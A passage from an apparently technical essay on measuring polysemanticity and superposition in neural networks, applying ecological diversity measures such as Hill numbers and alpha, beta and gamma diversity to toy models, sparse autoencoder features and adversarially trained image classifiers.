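| DPMI | Cluster in a mixture | Equal | Overlap of clusters | Prior favours more clusters in larger samples | No fixed maximum |
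| PRISM | One of 5 clusters | Equal | Cosine between descriptions | 1,000 excerpts from the top 1 percent | 1 to 5 concepts after conversion, if no cosine is negative |
| Jensen–Shannon separability | Class label | Equal | Overlap of activations | Labelled datasets | 0 to 1 |
| First-letter count | Letter | 1 if the latent fires on half its tokens, otherwise 0 | None | Tokens from the vocabulary | 0 to 26 |

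## From one neuron to a whole layer

Averaging a score over a layer shows how polysemantic its typical neuron is, but not how many concepts the layer covers. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and both respond equally to cats and cars. In another two-neuron layer, one neuron responds equally to cats and cars, and the other responds equally to Arabic script and film reviews. The neurons are equally polysemantic in both layers, but the second layer covers twice as many concepts.

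Ecologists have the same problem when they compare single woods with a whole region. R. H. Whittaker introduced three terms for this in 1960. Alpha is the average diversity within one site, gamma is the diversity of the whole region, and beta is gamma divided by alpha. For a layer, alpha is the average effective number of concepts in one component, and gamma is the effective number in the pooled response of all the components. Beta is the effective number of distinct components, which is how many equally diverse components with no concepts in common would produce the same gamma.

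The table gives the values at order 1 for two equally active neurons, each with two equal concepts.

| First neuron | Second neuron | Alpha | Gamma | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats, cars | Cats, cars | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Cats, cars | Cars, Arabic | 2 | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| Cats, cars | Arabic, film reviews | 2 | 4 | 2 |

### Beta and mutual information

At order 1, beta has a second meaning. Pick a random unit of the layer's total response, and note which neuron *N* it came from and which concept *C* caused it. Gamma is e^*H*(*C*), where *H*(*C*) is the entropy of the concept. Alpha is e^*H*(*C*|*N*), where *H*(*C*|*N*) is the entropy within a neuron, averaged over neurons in proportion to their response. Dividing gives

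beta = e^(*H*(*C*) − *H*(*C*|*N*)) = e^*I*(*C*;*N*)

The difference between the two entropies is the mutual information *I*(*C*;*N*), which measures how much knowing the neuron reduces uncertainty about the concept. In the last row of the table, knowing the neuron cuts four possible concepts to two, so the mutual information is ln 2 and beta is 2. In the first row, knowing the neuron does not reduce the uncertainty, so beta is 1. *Entropy and Diversity* also uses mutual information to describe how a large community divides into smaller ones.

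Mutual information is symmetric, so beta also equals the effective number of neurons divided by the effective number of neurons per concept. Suppose a layer has 512 equally active neurons and 4,096 equally common concepts, and the average neuron has 80 concepts. Beta is then 4,096/80 = 51.2, and the average concept is spread over 512/51.2 = 10 neurons. Beta cannot exceed the number of neurons, so alpha is at least gamma divided by that number. In this layer, the average neuron must have at least 4,096/512 = 8 concepts.

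Order 1 is also the safest choice when some neurons are much more active than others. Suppose neuron A produces 99 percent of a layer's response and has one concept, while neuron B produces the other 1 percent and has 100 other concepts. At order 0, alpha is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99 and gamma is 101, so beta is 50.8, which is far too many distinct components for a layer of two neurons. At order 1, beta is 1.06, which is also the effective number of neurons in this layer.

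A layer with one neuron for poodles and another for Labradors has a beta of 2, which seems too high for two such similar concepts. *How to partition diversity* (2014) gives versions of alpha and gamma that take similarity into account. If the two breeds have a similarity of 0.8, gamma and beta both fall to 1.11. The paper also defines a redundancy for each part of a community. In a layer, this could identify neurons whose concepts other neurons already cover.

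Alpha, beta and gamma don't detect superposition, because alpha and beta depend on how the features line up with the neurons. When two features on the neurons' axes rotate by 45 degrees, as in the example from Shi and colleagues, alpha rises from 1 to 2 and beta falls from 2 to 1, although the features still don't overlap. Gamma stays at 2 if the shares are calculated from squared activation, because rotation doesn't change the length of a vector. Measuring superposition requires the angles between the features.

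### The toy model

Researchers had suspected superposition for some time, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, knew of no unambiguous demonstration and set out to provide one. Their model squeezes a list *x* of *n* feature values into *d* numbers, with *d* smaller than *n*, and then tries to rebuild the list:

*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Column *W*ᵢ of the matrix *W* is the direction representing feature *i*. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by the importance the designer assigns to each feature.

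With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the model stores depends on how sparse they are. When every feature is always present, the model stores the two most important ones at right angles and leaves out the other three. When each feature is absent 80 percent of the time, it stores four features as two pairs, and the members of each pair point in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stores all five as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the model never stores more than two features, however sparse they are.

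The smallest case shows why the ReLU matters. Shi and colleagues analyse two features that are each 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, stored in a single number *h* as the first minus the second. ReLU(*h*) recovers the first feature exactly and ReLU(−*h*) the second, unless both are present, in which case they cancel and the model misses both. The expected squared error is 2*p*², compared with *p* for storing one feature perfectly and always reporting the other as absent. Storing both features in *h* is therefore better whenever *p* is below ½, or below ⅓ if the alternative is to drop one feature and guess its average value. A linear decoder does much worse on the shared code because it can explain only half the variance of each feature at any *p*.

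Elhage and colleagues then trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. They estimated the number of stored features by adding up the squared lengths of the columns of *W*, since a stored feature's column has a length near 1 and an ignored feature's column has a length near 0. As sparsity increased, the number of dimensions per stored feature fell unevenly, staying at ½ over a wide range where features formed opposite pairs. To see how features divided the space, they defined each feature's dimensionality as the fraction of a dimension it has to itself. The values clustered at fractions such as ¾, ⅔, ½ and ⅖, which correspond to tetrahedra, triangles, opposite pairs and pentagons. They thought there was a good chance that this geometry was partly peculiar to the toy model.

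### Capacity

A few weeks later the same quantity appeared under another name. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of feature *i* as

*C*ᵢ = (*W*ᵢ·*W*ᵢ)² / ((*W*ᵢ·*W*₁)² + … + (*W*ᵢ·*W*ₙ)²)

Capacity is 1 for a feature at right angles to all the others, and it falls as its overlap with them grows. Two features of equal length that point in opposite directions each have a capacity of ½. Shi and colleagues show that capacity equals the dimensionality defined by Elhage and colleagues, with the top and bottom of the fraction multiplied by the squared length of *W*ᵢ.

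Scherlis and colleagues prove that the capacities of all the features add up to at most *d*, the number of dimensions. The total equals *d* only if the features fall into groups at right angles to one another, with each group spread evenly over its own dimensions. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses the eigenvalues of *WW*ᵀ to derive this structure and classify the shapes found in the toy model.

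Capacity doesn't determine how polysemantic the neurons are. Six features in three dimensions can form three opposite pairs, one on each neuron's axis, so every neuron has two equal concepts and alpha is 2. They can also lie along the six long diagonals of an icosahedron. Each feature has a capacity of ½ in both arrangements, but alpha at order 1 is about 3.6 for the icosahedron in its usual position, using shares of squared activation.

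Total capacity is limited, so it must be divided among the features. If more capacity always lowers the loss, training should keep giving it to whichever feature would lower the loss most. At the optimum, a little more capacity would lower the loss by the same amount for every feature that shares dimensions. Features for which the reduction would be larger already have a full dimension, and those for which it would be smaller have none.

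Scherlis and colleagues work this out for a small network that squares its inputs. The result depends on kurtosis, a measure of how much of a feature's variation comes from rare, large values. If the kurtosis is 3 or less, the network stores each feature in full or ignores it. Above 3, features of intermediate importance share dimensions. A feature that is present with probability *p*, uniform around zero when present and zero otherwise, has a kurtosis of 1.8/*p*, so sharing becomes possible once *p* is below 0.6. At *p* = 0.01, a feature gets part of a dimension even if it has only about 1 percent of the importance needed for a whole one.

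### Proofs that superposition lowers the loss

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, prove how much superposition can help in a similar model, which replaces the ReLU with a power *t*^*m*, where *m* is odd, and drops the bias *b*. They ask how far the model can reduce the loss below what it would get by always outputting zero. If the features are at right angles, the best reduction is proportional to *pd*, because each dimension can represent only one feature. It is also proportional to *pd* when *m* = 1, even if the features overlap, so overlap does not help a linear model.

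For *m* of 3 or more, overlapping features can achieve a reduction proportional to *pd*^*m* if the inputs are sparse enough, with *p* below about 1/*d*^*m*. With ten dimensions and *m* = 3, the reduction is 1,000*p* instead of 10*p*, ignoring constant factors. Raising a dot product to the power *m* gives the dot product of two vectors with *d*^*m* entries each, so the network can separate features as if it had far more dimensions.

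The theorem requires more than *d*^*m* features, and for less sparse inputs the upper and lower bounds no longer match. The result also concerns the best possible weights, which training may not find. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner think it unlikely that gradient descent, the usual training method, reaches solutions as intricate as the one in their proof.

In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) use experiments and an approximate theory to study which solutions training finds in the ReLU model. They gave the model 10,000 equally common, equally important features, with 50 present at a time on average. Narrow layers stored some features and ignored the rest. Wider layers stored more, and at a critical width they stored all of them. Beyond that point, the loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to the width. The theory predicts that the critical width is proportional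 to *E* ln(*n*/*E*), where *n* is the total number of features and *E* is the average number present. For this experiment, the expression is about 265, which is multiplied by a constant of order 1 to give the predicted critical width.

### Capacity as a diversity

Capacity is a measure of ecological diversity. The derivation below is not a published result. It uses the Leinster–Cobbold formula, which accounts for similarity, but measures the similarity of two features by how much their directions overlap instead of by their meanings.

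Suppose a layer has *n* features of length 1 with equal shares, *p*ᵢ = 1/*n*, and let the likeness of two features be the squared cosine of the angle between them, *Z*ᵢⱼ = (*W*ᵢ·*W*ⱼ)². The ordinariness of feature *i* is then

(*Zp*)ᵢ = ((*W*ᵢ·*W*₁)² + … + (*W*ᵢ·*W*ₙ)²)/*n* = 1/(*nC*ᵢ)

because the numerator of *C*ᵢ is 1 for a vector of length 1. The diversity of order 0 is the sum of *p*ᵢ/(*Zp*)ᵢ over all features. Each term is (1/*n*) × *nC*ᵢ = *C*ᵢ, so

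diversity of order 0 = *C*₁ + … + *C*ₙ = total capacity

Total capacity is at most *d*, and diversity never increases with order, so diversity is at most *d* at every order from 0 upwards.

The same identity holds for features of unequal length if each feature's share is its squared length divided by the total. The limit holds for any shares at all, and there is a short proof. Keep the directions at length 1 and let *M* = *p*₁*W*₁*W*₁ᵀ + … + *p*ₙ*W*ₙ*W*ₙᵀ, so that the ordinariness of feature *i* is *W*ᵢᵀ*MW*ᵢ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

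1 = (*W*ᵢ·*W*ᵢ)² ≤ (*W*ᵢᵀ*MW*ᵢ)(*W*ᵢᵀ*M*⁻¹*W*ᵢ)

Therefore 1/(*Zp*)ᵢ is at most *W*ᵢᵀ*M*⁻¹*W*ᵢ. Multiplying by *p*ᵢ and adding up gives at most the trace of *M*⁻¹*M*, which is *d*. (If the features don't span the whole layer, the argument applies to the part they do span, and the limit is lower.)

The pentagon is a convenient check. Each feature makes angles of 72 degrees with two others and 144 degrees with the remaining two, and the squared cosines are 0.095 and 0.655. The denominator of the capacity is 1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655 = 2.5, so each feature has a capacity of 0.4 and the total is 2. The plain count is 5, which is 2.5 times the geometric count, and this gap reflects superposition.

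| Arrangement | Dimensions | Plain count | Capacity of each | Geometric count, order 0 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two features at right angles | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Opposite pair | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Triangle | 2 | 3 | 2/3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Pentagon | 2 | 5 | 2/5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Triangle with an opposite pair at right angles to it | 3 | 5 | 2/3 and 1/2 | 3 | 1.67 |
| Two features at 45 degrees | 2 | 2 | 2/3 | 1.33 | 1.5 |

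The last row shows that a gap does not prove that there are more features than dimensions. Two features at 45 degrees have the same ratio as a triangle, although the plane has room for both at right angles. The ratio measures overlap, and at order 2, with equal shares, it equals 1 plus the sum of the squared cosines between each feature and all the others, averaged over the features. Establishing superposition as a surplus of features requires comparing the plain count with the number of dimensions.

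Features can also overlap because they are related. Ivanov and colleagues distinguish these features, such as the days of the week, from features that share dimensions to save space, such as marine biology and abstract algebra. Comparing the geometric count with a count based on meaning would help separate the two cases. If the directions for poodles and Labradors have a cosine of 0.9, the geometric count is 1.10. If their similarity in meaning is 0.8, the count based on meaning is 1.11, so the overlap is about what their meanings would suggest. If the directions for cats and cars are opposite, the geometric count is 1 but the count based on meaning is 2.

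The geometric count is weak evidence of whether the network can recover the features. Three features arranged as a triangle can be recovered perfectly through a ReLU if only one is present, as Shi and colleagues show, but if all three are present equally, they cancel out and look like an empty input. How often that happens depends on the data, so it can't be worked out from the angles.

The limit of *d* comes from using squared cosines, which suit linear decoders. Scherlis and colleagues show that, for uncorrelated features of equal variance, capacity is the squared correlation between a feature's true value and the value read off along its direction, so each feature in an opposite pair has a capacity of ½. With a ReLU and *p* = 0.01, the model can explain 99 percent of each feature's variance, so a count based on recovered variance would be 1.98 in a single dimension.

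The limit can be higher with other likenesses. In Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner's model, the activation raises each overlap to the power *m*, so the natural likeness is the cosine to the power 2*m*. The same derivation applied to their longer vectors gives a limit of at most *d*^*m* instead of *d*. For *m* = 3, the pentagon counts as 3.2 features in two dimensions.

### Participation ratio and effective rank

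Two common measures of a layer's dimensionality have the same upper limit as the geometric count. Both are calculated from the principal components of the activations, which are perpendicular axes, and each axis's share is its fraction of the total variance. The participation ratio is the Hill number of order 2 of these shares. Effective rank, in one common version, is the Hill number of order 1. A layer with *d* dimensions has at most *d* such axes, so neither measure can exceed *d*, however many features the layer stores.

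If the features are independent, with equal variance and directions of length 1, the participation ratio equals the geometric count at order 2, and effective rank equals the Vendi Score of the feature directions, with cosine as the similarity measure.

For *n* such features in random directions, the participation ratio is about *nd*/(*n* + *d* − 1). In a layer of 512 dimensions, this gives:

| Features | Participation ratio |
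|---|---|
| 100 | 84 |
| 512 | 256 |
| 5,000 | 465 |
| 100,000 | 509 |

A layer with 509 features at right angles and no superposition would also have a participation ratio of 509. A low value is not evidence against superposition either. If one direction accounts for half of the variance, the participation ratio cannot exceed 4, however the remaining variance is distributed.

Guo and colleagues' participation ratio can exceed the width of the layer because they apply the formula to the squared lengths of the feature directions instead of the variances along perpendicular axes. There is one length for each feature, so the result can be as high as *n*. In their trained models, it exceeded the layer's width at every width they tested, and the ratio of the result to the width peaked near the critical width.

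This works in a toy model because *W* is known. In a trained language model, someone has to estimate the features first, as *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) does with sparse autoencoders. The gap between the two counts is then only as reliable as those estimates. For example, feature splitting could double the plain count while hardly changing the geometric count, so the layer would seem to have twice as much superposition.

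## Entropy of sparse autoencoder features as a measure of superposition

The closest published use of a Hill number on the inside of a network is a count of the features in a whole layer. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues train an SAE on the layer's activations and use its latents as the list of concepts. They run many inputs through the layer and add up each latent's activation. A latent's share is its total divided by the total for all latents:

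*p*ᵢ = total activation of latent *i* / total activation of all latents

They then compute the Hill number of order 1, which they call the number of effective features, and divide it by *N*, the number of neurons:

*F* = e^*H*(*p*)

ψ = *F*/*N*

If five latents are equally active in a layer of two neurons, *F* is 5 and ψ is 2.5. Bereska and colleagues define superposition as a ψ above 1. *F* estimates the layer's gamma, so it does not show how many concepts any one neuron responds to.

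They justify using total activation by the SAE's sparsity penalty, which charges each latent in proportion to its activation and so makes activation a kind of budget. According to their appendix, a latent's activation equals the part of the input that the other latents leave for it to explain, divided by λ, the strength of the penalty. But setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives a different result for directions of length one:

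*z*ᵢ = (part left for latent *i*) − λ/2

The penalty therefore subtracts the same constant from each active latent's activation, which shrinks weak ones proportionally more. With λ at 0.1, two latents that should have activations of 1 and 0.1 end up at 0.95 and 0.05, and the weaker one's share falls from 9 percent to 5 percent. A real SAE follows this rule only roughly, because it computes its activations in one pass with fixed weights. Still, a stronger penalty will tend to make the shares more unequal and *F* smaller.

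### How many neurons the features need

Bereska and colleagues interpret *F* as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference. They base this on Shannon's source coding theorem, which gives the average number of bits needed to record a random symbol. Eight equally likely symbols have an entropy of 3 bits, so three on-off neurons can transmit any one of the symbols. But *F* is 8, the number of symbols, rather than 3, the number of neurons needed. A layer also has to hold several features at once, each with its own strength, which the theorem does not cover.

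Suppose a layer has two features with shares of 0.99 and 0.01. *F* is 1.06, but if the features vary independently, the layer needs two dimensions to keep them at right angles, however rare one of them is. In general, a layer with no overlap needs as many dimensions as it has features, which is the order 0 count.

If some overlap is acceptable, the number of dimensions needed depends on how many features are active together. Shi and colleagues report a theorem that if one fixed linear map has to read every feature to within a set error, the required width grows roughly with the square of the number of features active at once, but only with the logarithm of the total number of features. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) likewise concludes that a layer can store exponentially many accessible features as long as few are active on any input. *F* does not depend on which features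 are active together. Two features with equal total activation give an *F* of 2 whether or not they are ever active together, but if they never are, a ReLU can read both from a single number.

*F* can't exceed the number of active latents, so when ψ is above 1, the active latents outnumber the dimensions. If each latent is a separate feature of the network, the layer must then be in superposition. A layer can also be in superposition when ψ is below 1. For example, a layer might have 512 dimensions and 5,000 features, with 100 features splitting 90 percent of the activation equally and the other 4,900 splitting the rest equally. *F* is then 204 and ψ is 0.40, even though 5,000 directions can't fit into 512 dimensions without overlapping.

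### The case for order 1

Bereska and colleagues call order 1 the theoretically principled choice. They argue that only Shannon entropy has these five properties: it gives the shortest average code, it adds up over independent sets of features, it changes continuously, it is highest when all features have equal shares, and it rises with each added feature.

The coding property belongs to order 1, but it concerns bits. Additivity holds at every order, because Hill numbers multiply when two independent sets of shares combine, so their logarithms add. These logarithms are called Rényi entropies, after Alfréd Rényi. *Information theory and generalized statistics* explains that Rényi was looking for the most general class of information measures that add up over independent systems. At every order above 0, the entropy is also continuous and is highest when the shares are equal.

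Entropy lacks the last property, because adding a concept can lower it. Ten equal concepts have an *F* of 10, but adding an eleventh that takes 90 percent of the response lowers *F* to 1.74. Adding a concept with share *s* changes the entropy from *H* to (1 − *s*)*H* plus the entropy of the split between *s* and 1 − *s*. A new concept raises *F* only if its share is below about 24 percent when *F* is 10, or about 0.05 percent when *F* is 5,600. Of the orders from 0 upwards, order 0 is the only one at which adding a concept always raises the diversity.

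For the uniqueness claim, they cite *The Shannon and the Von Neumann entropy of random networks* (2010), which examines how two kinds of entropy are related in random networks. A more relevant result is Faddeev's theorem, which *A Characterization of Entropy in Terms of Information Loss* (2011) restates. Its most important condition here is strong additivity, or the chain rule. If the concepts fall into separate groups, this rule makes the total entropy equal to the entropy of the groups' shares plus the average entropy within a group, weighted by share. *Approaches to causality and multi-agent paradoxes in non-classical theories* (2021) notes that Rényi entropies of orders other than 1 do not generally obey it.

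For example, suppose half of a layer's response goes to two equally common animals and half to eight equally common vehicles. At order 1, multiplying the number of groups, 2, by the geometric mean of 2 and 8, which is 4, gives 8, the same as a direct calculation. At order 2, the direct calculation gives 6.4 rather than 8, so the rule fails.

The chain rule is useful for dividing a layer's diversity among its parts, and it links beta to mutual information. Testing for superposition does not require the chain rule, because the test compares a number of directions with a number of dimensions. Order 0 is the most direct measure for this comparison but the hardest to estimate, so order 1 is a reasonable compromise.

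### Toy models and larger dictionaries

To check the measure against known features, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy models of the kind that Elhage and colleagues introduced. Each represented 20 features with five neurons, and the probability that a feature was absent ranged from 0.001 to 0.999. They then trained an SAE with 40 latents on 10,000 activation vectors from each model. The value of ψ calculated from the SAE correlated at 0.94 with the reference value calculated from the toy model's weights. An older measure, the sum of the squared weights divided by *N*, works well on the toy model's weights but failed on the SAE's, giving values from 0.1 to 0.7 where the expected range was 1 to 4.

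The correlation is good evidence that an SAE can be used to rank these models by superposition. It is weaker evidence that the counts are accurate, since an estimate that was always double the true count would also have a correlation of 1. The models also differed mainly in sparsity, so any score that rose steadily with sparsity would have correlated well. The correlation stayed high for most SAE settings, but it dropped when the penalty was extreme and when the dictionary was too small, or so large that it split features.

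Bereska and colleagues tested the effect of dictionary size in a separate experiment. They trained a network with 64 hidden neurons on three tasks, each of which was to determine whether its own four input bits contained an odd number of ones. Three further inputs specified which task to do. They then trained SAEs with 32 to 1,024 latents on the hidden layer. With λ at 0.1 or 1, *F* levelled off as the dictionary grew. With λ at 0.01, it kept rising through feature splitting, and with λ at 10 the SAE suppressed the features entirely.

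They compare the problem to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter, and take the plateau as a sign that they are measuring the network's own structure. But the height of the plateau depends on the penalty, and the experiment offers no independent way to choose the right penalty. The SAE's training loss can't be used to choose it either. *Interpretability as Compression* argues that optimising an SAE only for reconstruction and sparsity favours extremely wide and sparse dictionaries.

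An example by Makelov and others, described by Shi and colleagues, suggests that a penalty of 0.1 does not always prevent an inflated feature count. The data come from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, so there are only two true features. But a random dictionary of 1,000 latents has a lower combined loss than the best dictionary of two for every penalty λ up to about 7. An SAE that found such a solution could yield a count of hundreds of effective features.

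Bereska and colleagues hope to detect splitting by looking for latents that always fire together. This would catch exact duplicates, but a sparsity penalty makes an autoencoder less likely to use two latents where one would do, so split latents are more likely to fire on different inputs. In GPT-2 small, Makelov and others found one simple property of a sentence split across at least ten latents, which fired on mostly separate sets of prompts. A measure that uses how similar latents' directions or meanings are could still count these as related.

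They also tried to account for latents that fire together by using the eigenvalues of the latents' covariance matrix. They abandoned this approach, writing that the matrix of a layer with *N* neurons has a rank of at most *N*, so the count could never exceed *N*. This limit holds for the layer's own activations, but not for latents that have passed through a ReLU. For example, if a layer's only neuron, *h*, takes the values 1 and −1, the latents ReLU(*h*) and ReLU(−*h*) have the activation patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the paper's matrix for these patterns has rank 2. An eigenvalue count is therefore still possible, and it would count two latents that always fire in proportion to each other as one.

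### Dropout, compiled programs and grokking

Dropout is a training method that switches off a random selection of neurons at each step. On the odd-or-even tasks, Bereska and colleagues found that stronger dropout lowered *F* by up to 50 percent, with the sharpest drop in narrow networks. One might have expected ψ to rise, because earlier work by Marshall and Kirchner found that dropout makes neurons more polysemantic. The network spreads each feature over several neurons, which protects the feature when some of them are switched off.

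These findings are compatible because *F* measures gamma, while the polysemanticity of a typical neuron is alpha. Suppose 64 equally active neurons each have one concept of their own, and dropout leaves the layer with 32 equally common concepts, each spread evenly over eight neurons. The average neuron then has four concepts instead of one, while the layer's total has halved. Bereska and colleagues offer a similar explanation, though they did not measure how many neurons each feature used. Accuracy also fell as dropout increased, so the network may have failed to learn some of the lost features.

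The next experiment used Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer. One program reversed a sequence of up to five digits and another sorted it. The compiled reversal network had 45 dimensions but only about 12 effective features, so ψ was about 0.3. Bereska and colleagues then forced the network's activations through fewer and fewer dimensions. ψ rose towards 1 and levelled off there. After that, *F* fell along with the number of dimensions, and eventually the network could no longer do the task. Transformers trained from scratch also converged to 12 features for reversal and 10 for sorting.

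Their explanation is that these tasks use most of their features on every input, so there is too little sparsity for superposition to work. The experiment is the best evidence that *F* can be close to a real count, because *F* predicted the width below which performance suffered. They make the same point, cautiously, in a footnote. But if the dozen features have similar shares, every Hill number would be about 12, so the result would not be evidence for order 1 over the others.

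Grokking is a sudden improvement on new examples long after a network has memorised its training data. Bereska and colleagues trained a small network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 53, and saved it at 100 points during training. *F* dropped sharply when the network began to generalise. Over the whole run, *F* had a correlation of 0.908 with the local learning coefficient, an estimate of a model's complexity based on the shape of the loss around its current weights.

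That correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because it comes from a single training run and any two quantities that mostly fall during training will correlate. The reported p-value, below 0.001, is not meaningful because the 100 saved models are not independent, since each one developed from the one before. The timing of the drop is more interesting, because the learning coefficient declined smoothly through the transition. Repeating the run with other random seeds would show whether the sharp drop is typical.

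### Between 1 and 41 features per dimension

The only language model in the study is Pythia-70M, with 70 million parameters. Bereska and colleagues used existing SAEs with 32,768 latents per site and ran 20,000 text excerpts through the model. *F* was highest for the MLPs, the blocks of neurons between attention layers, and lowest for attention. It rose in the early layers, fell in the middle, and rose again before a final decline. Bereska and colleagues note that studies of intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe a layer's activations, have also found a peak in the early to middle layers.

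The most detailed numbers are for the layer labelled MLP 1, which is probably the second, since the numbering starts at 0. The SAE works on the MLP's output, so "per neuron" means per each of the output's 512 dimensions. About 21,000 latents were active. The text gives 5,600 effective features, but a figure caption gives 10,000, described as 20 times the number of neurons.

They also report that the latents' shares follow a power law, so the order 2 value can be estimated. If the law is exact, the share of the *k*th largest latent must fall as 1/*k*^0.79 for the value to drop from 21,000 at order 0 to 5,600 at order 1. The table gives the resulting estimate and the one for 10,000.

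| Count | Features | Per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Order 0 | 21,000 | 41 |
| Order 1, from the figure caption | 10,000 | 20 |
| Order 1, from the text | 5,600 | 11 |
| Order 2, estimated from 10,000 | 1,700 | 3.4 |
| Order 2, estimated from 5,600 | 480 | 0.9 |

The order 2 rows are only rough, because real shares rarely follow a power law exactly and a few very active latents would change their values a lot. Still, the same layer could have 41 features per dimension or fewer than one, depending on the order. If superposition means a ψ above 1, someone using order 2 might conclude that the layer had no superposition.

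*F* levelled off after about 20,000 samples, so more text would probably not change it much. A different dictionary still might, because an SAE with 64 times as many latents as dimensions could split many features across several latents.

Bereska and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They describe *F* as a proxy for the complexity of a representation, not a literal count, and recommend it only for comparing networks measured in the same way. The limits they list include the SAE's sensitivity to its settings and starting point, latents that play no part in the network's computation, features that are not single directions, and features spread over several layers. They also warn that the count depends on the data and treats correlated features as if each contributed separately.

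Comparisons that use the same λ, however, are fair only if the activations are on the same scale. Suppose two layers represent the same features in the same way, but one has activations *c* times as large. The SAE's reconstruction error grows by a factor of *c*² and its sparsity penalty by only *c*, so a penalty of λ acts like λ/*c*. With *c* = 10, a λ of 0.1 has the effect of 0.01, and in the dictionary experiment one of those values gave a plateau and the other gave continued growth.

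### Adversarial training

The study's main comparison concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that make a network give a wrong answer. Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition makes networks vulnerable to them. If many features overlap with a target feature, an attacker can nudge all of them slightly, and the interference adds up. Adversarial training, which adds such examples to the training data, should then reduce superposition.

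In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) studied toy models with 100 features and 20 hidden units, where the amount of superposition is known. Models with more superposition were generally easier to attack, apart from a dip in vulnerability where features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension at a given sparsity. In the pair of models they examined most closely, the one without adversarial training had twice as much interference on average.

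Bereska and colleagues tested the prediction on networks that classify images, from single-layer networks to ResNet-18. They varied the strength of the attacks used in training, the number of classes and the size of the network, and measured how *F* changed. On tasks with two classes, *F* as much as doubled, but with ten classes it fell by up to 60 percent. Networks with 8 hidden units lost features at every level of task difficulty, while those with 512 gained features even with ten classes. In ResNet-18, early layers lost up to half of their effective features and deep layers gained up to four times as many, but the gain in the deep layers disappeared when the network was a quarter as wide.

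They conclude that a network with spare capacity adds features to defend against attacks, while a network without it uses fewer. Both trends were statistically significant (p < 0.001), though there were exceptions. With three classes, *F* often rose under weak attacks and fell under strong ones, which the straight lines they fitted to the data would not show.

Differences in activation scale could account for some of these changes, because adversarial training may well make a layer's activations larger or smaller, and every SAE in this experiment used a λ of 0.1. Bereska and colleagues don't mention rescaling the activations in their training details. Gorton and Lewis standardised theirs before training SAEs on ResNet-18, which removes overall differences in scale. Repeating the experiment with standardised activations would be a simple way to check whether the change of sign is real.

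The two groups seem to disagree about ResNet-18. Gorton and Lewis found that SAEs reconstructed the more robust networks better with the same number of active latents. They took this as a sign of less superposition and wrote that they had no other explanation. Shi and colleagues consider the link between reconstruction error and feature count limited, because nobody has tested the possible confounds.

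Both findings could be right, because they rest on different measures. Reconstruction error with a fixed number of active latents depends mostly on how many features appear in a single input, whereas *F* depends on how many appear across the whole dataset. For example, an SAE with eight active latents can accurately reconstruct a layer that uses 10,000 features but only five at a time, and poorly reconstruct one that uses 100 features all at once. Adversarial training could therefore make each image simpler to describe while increasing the variety of features across images.

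## Testing whether a measure tracks polysemanticity

Nobody knows the true number of features in ResNet-18, so neither study of it can be checked against that number. An ecologist can check an estimate by counting every tree in a small plot. The closest equivalent for a network is to use artificial data made from concepts the experimenter has chosen. When the concepts are unknown, researchers have tried to prove how any valid measure must behave, or have repeated an analysis to see whether it finds the same features again.

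### Concepts known in advance

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, define the polysemanticity of an SAE as

*P* = average over latents of (1 − *m*)

where *m* is the largest squared cosine between a latent's direction and any true concept direction. A latent that points exactly along one concept contributes 0, and an equal mixture of two concepts at right angles contributes 0.5.

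If the concepts are at right angles and the latent is a combination of them, its squared cosines add up to 1, so they can serve as shares. The Hill number of order infinity is 1 divided by the largest share, so each latent contributes 1 − 1/D_∞. The contribution depends only on the largest share, as two latents show:

| Shares | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order ∞ | Contribution to *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
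| 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 and five of 0.1 | 6 | 4.47 | 3.33 | 2 | 0.5 |

*P* is therefore a poor standard for testing a measure that is supposed to tell two concepts from six.

Using only the largest cosine helps when concepts overlap. In the pentagon from the toy model, a latent that matches one feature exactly also has a squared cosine of 0.095 or 0.655 with each of the other four. Converting all five values to shares would give this latent an effective number of 3.33 at order 2, while *P* correctly gives it 0. But in a crowded space, *P* is also low for latents that match no concept. With 20 randomly placed concepts in six dimensions, a latent in a random direction typically has a squared cosine of about 0.62 with the nearest concept. It therefore contributes only 0.38, less than an equal mixture of two concepts at right angles.

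Toy models, such as those that Bereska and colleagues used to check their entropy measure, usually have few features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generate data on a much larger scale, with features that overlap, occur together and form hierarchies. They describe the benchmark as a lower bound, because an SAE design that fails when every concept really is a direction is unlikely to work on a language model. The same reasoning applies to measures of polysemanticity.

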